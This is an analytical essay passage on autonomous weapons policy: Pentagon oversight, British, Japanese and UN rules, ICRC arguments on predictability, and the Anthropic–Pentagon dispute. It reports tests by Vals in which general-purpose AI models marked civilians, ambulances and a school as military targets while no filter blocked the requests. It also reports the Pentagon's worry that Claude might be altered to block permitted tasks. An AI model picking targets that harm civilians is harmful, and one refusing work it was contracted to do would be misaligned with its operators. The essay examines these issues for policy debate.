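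ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the Pentagon accepted both of the auditors' recommendations, to give the council a formal charter and to deal with the staff shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after publication, too soon to conclude much. However, officials had also told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office was being reorganised.

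These figures measure the department's capacity to oversee AI, not the quality of its weapons. A well-run weapons programme can test thoroughly without help from a central office. Outsiders cannot check whether a programme has done so, because the Pentagon publishes little about individual senior reviews.

### How Britain and Japan differ

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a British Ministry of Defence policy on all military AI, requires systems to perform as expected within acceptable limits. The ministry must keep reviewing and testing those limits, particularly when a system learns or moves to a new setting. The policy also rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". A 2024 rulebook, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, turns the policy's principles into duties for project teams.

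Japan's Ministry of Defense published guidelines in June 2025 for research on military equipment that uses AI. Officials classify a project as high or low risk, depending on how much the AI influences the use of destructive force. High-risk projects then go through a legal and policy review, followed by a technical review. The ministry will not develop a lethal weapon that operates with no human involvement.

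Britain and Japan therefore rule out some weapons that the American directive would allow after review. The difference may be smaller in practice, because "context-appropriate" involvement could mean approving every target or choosing the area and time in advance, which a commander of an American autonomous weapon would also do. The directive is more specific than the British policy about who must approve a weapon and what they must check. Japan's guidelines can stop a bad design early, but they give less protection against later drift or a hasty update because they cover research and development. None of the three countries has published a maximum failure rate for autonomous weapons.

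### What the UN talks have agreed

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members endorsed non-binding principles on these weapons. Under these principles, anyone who develops such a weapon should consider its physical security and its protection against hacking and false data, and risk assessments should be part of its design, testing and use.

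The convention's group of government experts has since worked on more detailed rules. In its 2023 report, the group called for limits, where necessary, on a weapon's targets and on the duration, area and scale of its use. A working draft from May 2025 added provisions on realistic testing. It would also have ruled out weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and control as the law of war requires. Like the American directive, the draft included testing but did not set a pass mark.

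By November 2026 the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The convention's members then met in Geneva for the review conference they hold every five years. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with two other organisations, had urged them to allow one year to negotiate a binding protocol.

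The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker decision. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A binding treaty is still possible, but nobody has committed to one.

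The outcome was largely due to the convention's consensus rule, which lets any one of its 128 members block a proposal. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. A month earlier, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Those states could draft a treaty outside the convention, but it would not bind military powers that refused to join.

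The ICRC regretted the decision and repeated its call for a treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. To apply such a ban, states would have to agree on how to judge predictability. Banning particular models would not be enough, because a weapon's predictability varies with its surroundings. The treaty would probably have to cover each weapon along with where and under what conditions it is used, and require the user to show test results for those conditions.

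## Would more predictable weapons answer the objections to them?

More predictable weapons would answer some of the objections. Better engineering could reduce misidentification and give commanders more control over where, when and what a weapon attacks. It would help less with judgements about surrender, civilian status and proportionality, which often depend on facts that do not appear in an image. It could not satisfy people who believe that a machine should never decide to kill.

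A report for the RCRC Conference (2022), a meeting of the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement, describes image recognition as "brittle" and open to manipulation. Its more fundamental concern is that autonomous weapons would replace human decisions about life and death with sensors and software. A developer could answer the objection about brittleness with test results, but not this moral objection.

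### Misidentification and loss of control

The benefit of better target recognition depends on the target. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) compares two weapons. One responds to the signature of a type of military submarine and is unlikely to attack a merchant ship. The other is meant to attack utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, but could easily attack similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. More training data might make the first weapon even safer, but it would not enable the second to distinguish trucks carrying soldiers from trucks carrying civilians.

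A separate objection is that people lose control over the weapon's attacks. Because the user cannot know exactly what the weapon will attack, the ICRC concludes that the commander must judge in advance every attack it could make, anywhere in the area and at any time during its use, allowing for foreseeable changes. Tight limits on area and time make this judgement manageable, and a reliable runtime monitor can enforce those limits, so engineering answers much of this objection.

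### Facts that are not in the image

The ICRC doubts that a weapon working from general target profiles can make some of the judgements the law requires. A soldier who puts down a rifle and raises his hands may look to a sensor much like one who is about to fire. Countries disagree on what a white flag means. Belgium and France treat it as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base loses protection during the theft if he does it to help the enemy, but not if he does it for personal gain.

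Software could learn to recognise surrender better, because a surrendering soldier's movements are visible. The ICRC's claim that only humans can interpret them reliably is a judgement about technology, and it could become out of date. But neither software nor a person could identify the thief's motive from an image alone. A person has an advantage over software because they can question the thief, ask local forces or watch where he goes.

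Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose a weapon may attack a radar beside a market at any time in a 12-hour period. The market is empty for eight of those hours and has 30 people within range of the blast for the other four. The average is ten people, but any actual attack would endanger either none or 30, and the commander has to judge whether the attack is proportionate without knowing which.

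Engineering can remove much of this uncertainty. The commander could restrict the weapon to the eight empty hours, or the weapon could hold fire whenever it detected people. Neither measure determines how many civilian deaths would be excessive for that radar. That depends on how important the radar is to the battle, and the radar looks the same after the battle has moved elsewhere. Banning all attacks near civilians would avoid the question, but it would also rule out some attacks that the law allows.

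### Should a machine decide to kill?

L'Osservatorio, an Italian research centre on civilian victims of war, summarises the main ethical objections as the loss of human agency and dignity and the erosion of moral responsibility. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, called fully autonomous weapons an affront to dignity. He said AI should never kill people "without meaningful human control".

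The ICRC accepts that a human always decides to launch an autonomous weapon, and one reply is that the machine therefore decides nothing. But while an artillery commander chooses a place and a time, even without seeing who is there, someone who activates an autonomous weapon may choose only a general area and a type of target, so nobody has decided to attack the particular people it kills.

The dignity objection has little force against a weapon that shoots down missiles and the most force against one that targets people. Crewed vehicles are a harder case. The ICRC would ban autonomous attacks aimed directly at people but allow some on tanks, fighter jets and warships. A tank crew does not seem to have less dignity than a soldier on foot. The legal reason for the distinction is stronger, since a tank's status as a lawful target changes less often than a person's.

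Predictability helps answer the objection about moral responsibility, because if a weapon behaves as it did in its trials, a commander cannot plausibly claim that nobody could have foreseen the result. It does not answer objections based on dignity, which would still apply to a weapon that killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do. Someone concerned only with the number of deaths might welcome such a weapon.

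### Prohibit, restrict and explain

Since May 2021, the ICRC has called for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The treaty would let the rest target only objects that are military by nature, such as radars and tanks, and only in places without civilians. It would also limit the duration, area and scale of their use, and require a human supervisor who could intervene. Armed forces already use most autonomous weapons in roughly this way, so the treaty would mainly affect future ones.

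The 2026 paper argues that using an unpredictable weapon amounts to "blind firing". The law requires an attacker to aim at a specific military target, and a user who does not know what a weapon will attack cannot do that. This is a convincing reason to require that users can predict what a weapon will do, but less clearly a reason to require that anyone can explain how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it worked, because they knew from experience what it did. Similarly, a recogniser that had completed 30,000 clean trials in one desert might be predictable there even if nobody could explain its answers. Unlike aspirin, though, a weapon faces an enemy who tries to defeat it. When the enemy changes tactics, the old trials may no longer apply, and an explanation of how the recogniser works may be the best guide to what it will do next.

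The ICRC also doubts that probabilities would be enough to justify using complex swarms, which may behave in ways that no single drone does. That doubt cannot apply to every weapon, since commanders already rely on probabilities when they fire artillery. With artillery, however, a person chooses the point around which the shells scatter.

When the ICRC announced its position, one expert told Defense One (2021) that the debate would turn to the meaning of terms such as "unpredictable autonomous weapon". The word "sufficiently" is open to the same dispute, as is "sufficient confidence" in the American directive.

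*'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, by the British organisation Article 36, argues that when nobody can understand how a weapon works, it is harder to predict what it will do and to hold anyone responsible. It points out that civilian law already requires some automated systems to be understandable and to give explanations to people they harm. A similar rule for weapons would prohibit some designs, give those who review new weapons something to examine, and help courts judge how people had used the weapons it allowed.

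The proposal depends on explanations describing what the software really does, but some do not, such as the one that attributed a truck's correct identification to the cloudy sky. A rule that accepted any plausible explanation would achieve little, and a strict rule might exclude most neural networks. Suppose a readable program labels 2% of civilian vehicles as targets and an opaque network labels 0.5%. On a road with 900 civilian vehicles, the program would mislabel 18 and the network four or five. If those rates held in war, requiring the readable program would endanger more civilians. But the network's error rate might rise without warning in unfamiliar surroundings, and reviewers would find it harder to predict where.

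### Software that can only refuse

Scholz and Galliott, in *AI in Weapons*, argue that a ban on AI in weapons could lead to more deaths. They propose "minimally-just" AI, which never chooses a target. A person orders the attack, and the weapon cancels it if it unexpectedly detects a protected symbol, a protected site or a sign of surrender. They contrast this with the much harder task of building software that tries to work out everything the law permits. Their examples of attacks that minimally-just AI might prevent include a missile strike on a Red Cross facility and a bomb that hits a bridge just as a passenger train arrives.

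Suppose that 50 of every 10,000 attacks would hit something protected. A check that detected 80% of these would prevent 40 of them. If it also wrongly cancelled 1% of the lawful attacks, about 100 would be lost. Most armed forces could probably accept that trade-off, except in urgent defence.

The argument depends on software recognising protected people and places, and recent evidence is discouraging. Vals, an American firm that evaluates AI, asked models from eight companies to pick military targets in drone and satellite images. According to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, the models regularly picked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers. Vals also used satellite images of a school in Minab, Iran, where a reported American strike in February 2026 killed more than 150 people, mostly children. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked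 an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that one model, Claude Opus 5.5, marked the school as a target in 69% of trials.

These were general-purpose models, and Vals had asked them only to find targets. Even so, OpenAI's three models never marked the school. Software trained to detect ambulances and red crosses might do much better. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes existing systems that look for civilians and humanitarian symbols and can pause an attack. A weapon may be able to avoid protected sites without image recognition, by comparing its target's coordinates with a list of those sites, although somebody has to keep the list up to date.

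Even a perfect version would leave many people unprotected, because most civilians do not wear a symbol. The proposal also does little to support the case for autonomous weapons. A weapon that can only cancel a human order does not select its own targets, so it would fall outside the ICRC's definition, and a country could ban autonomous weapons and still fit this check to its missiles.

### Three possible side effects

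Improvements that prevent mistakes may also make weapons more effective, so that armed forces use them more often. If n is the number of attacks, b the share that would hit something protected, and r the share of those that a check prevents, the number of wrongful attacks is

N = n · b · (1 − r)

| Attacks | Check | Wrongful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | None | 50 |
| 10,000 | Prevents 80% | 10 |
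| 50,000 | Prevents 80% | 50 |
| 100,000 | Prevents 80% | 100 |

A fivefold increase in attacks would cancel out the benefit. A smaller increase could do the same if commanders trusted the check enough to attack closer to civilians, since b would then rise too.

There are signs of wider use. The ICRC reports that developers are extending autonomy to more kinds of target and to offensive weapons. According to Vision of Humanity, the United States had struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran by 9 April 2026 with the help of the Maven Smart System. Maven helps people choose targets and is not an autonomous weapon. The total does not show how many strikes would have happened without it.

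The reply is that a cap on attacks or a boundary works no matter how accurate the weapon is. More use may also mean less harm if the new weapon replaces a worse one, such as unguided shells. That argument fails if the new attacks are added to the old ones.

Operators may also trust a better weapon too much. Scholz and Galliott warn that people who rely on machines for difficult decisions may lose the skill to make them. IBTimes UK cites a Bloomberg report that some American personnel involved in the Minab strike relied too heavily on Maven. Palantir, which makes Maven, said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Rare errors are also harder to guard against. An operator who checks 200 labels a day comes across 20 wrong ones a day if the error rate is one in ten, but only one every 50 days if it is one in 10,000.

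Predictability, unlike reliability alone, can reduce this danger. A crew that knows its recogniser fails in fog can check every label in fog and fewer on clear days. Supervisors can also insert known errors to see whether operators notice them, much as airport security staff add fake images of weapons to X-ray scans. Neither method helps much when a failure is unforeseen or when operators have only seconds to decide.

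Finally, an enemy may learn to predict the weapon too. If the weapon always holds fire near a red cross, for example, enemy soldiers may misuse the symbol. Scholz and Galliott reply that armed forces could check suspicious sites with the Red Cross, and that their weapon would react only to protected objects that the planners had not expected. They also want to publish the recognition software and its data so that researchers can find and correct its weaknesses. Publication would also help attackers find those weaknesses, so it would work only if the corrections came faster than the attacks.

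A more general reply is that users and enemies need not know the same things. A commander needs to know what a weapon will attack, but the weapon can vary its route and timing without changing its targets. Enemies will still recognize some of its restraint, as the Serbian troops who drove civilian cars in Kosovo recognized NATO's. An enemy who exploits this restraint usually saves a target from attack, which is bad for the attacker but less serious than making the weapon fire at civilians.

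### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Reliability became a matter of public dispute in February 2026. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, restricted their military use for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted both restrictions removed.

On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive explained his refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He did not reject such weapons permanently, and said they might prove critical to national defence. According to Amodei, Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted. He added that the weapons would also need oversight and safeguards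 that did not yet exist.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the same day that the department did not want "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement". He asked Anthropic to allow use for "all lawful purposes", and said this would prevent the company from jeopardising critical operations, according to Common Dreams. The AP noted that he gave no details about those purposes.

The two statements are less contradictory than they seem. Amodei was describing weapons that select and attack targets with no human in the loop. A commander still has to activate such a weapon, and officials could count that decision as human involvement. The Pentagon could therefore say it doesn't want weapons that operate without human involvement and still want some that Anthropic would refuse to support.

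In March, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which limited the use of its products in defence work. Anthropic challenged this in two courts. In August, a judge in California called the decision "illegal and baseless", according to the Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). The government had argued that the dispute was about contract terms, not the company's opinions, and that Anthropic's restrictions could disable military systems during operations. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. AP's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block tasks that the contract allowed.

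Both sides were therefore worried about predictability. Anthropic doubted that Claude could be relied on to choose targets, and the Pentagon doubted that Claude would reliably follow orders. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, repeated the Pentagon's position on 20 November, complaining that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. By then, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government had urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

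Amodei's statement gives no failure rate, but the Vals results, in which Anthropic's models did worst, support his claim about reliability. An Anthropic spokesperson repeated that current systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but pointed out that Vals had tested image recognition, not performance in a real operation. The claim applies to general-purpose models like Claude, and little can be inferred from it about a gun that shoots down missiles or a recogniser built for one narrow task.

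Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, argues that such company "red lines" set a low bar because they draw attention away from software that helps people choose targets. The Minab strike supports this argument if overreliance on Maven contributed to it, because a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have prevented the strike. According to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*, Anthropic has since gone further, with rules announced on 8 October that bar customers from using Claude to build targeting or fire-control software. But in Vals's tests, no automated filter blocked any request to pick targets, and Anthropic said it was building further safeguards.
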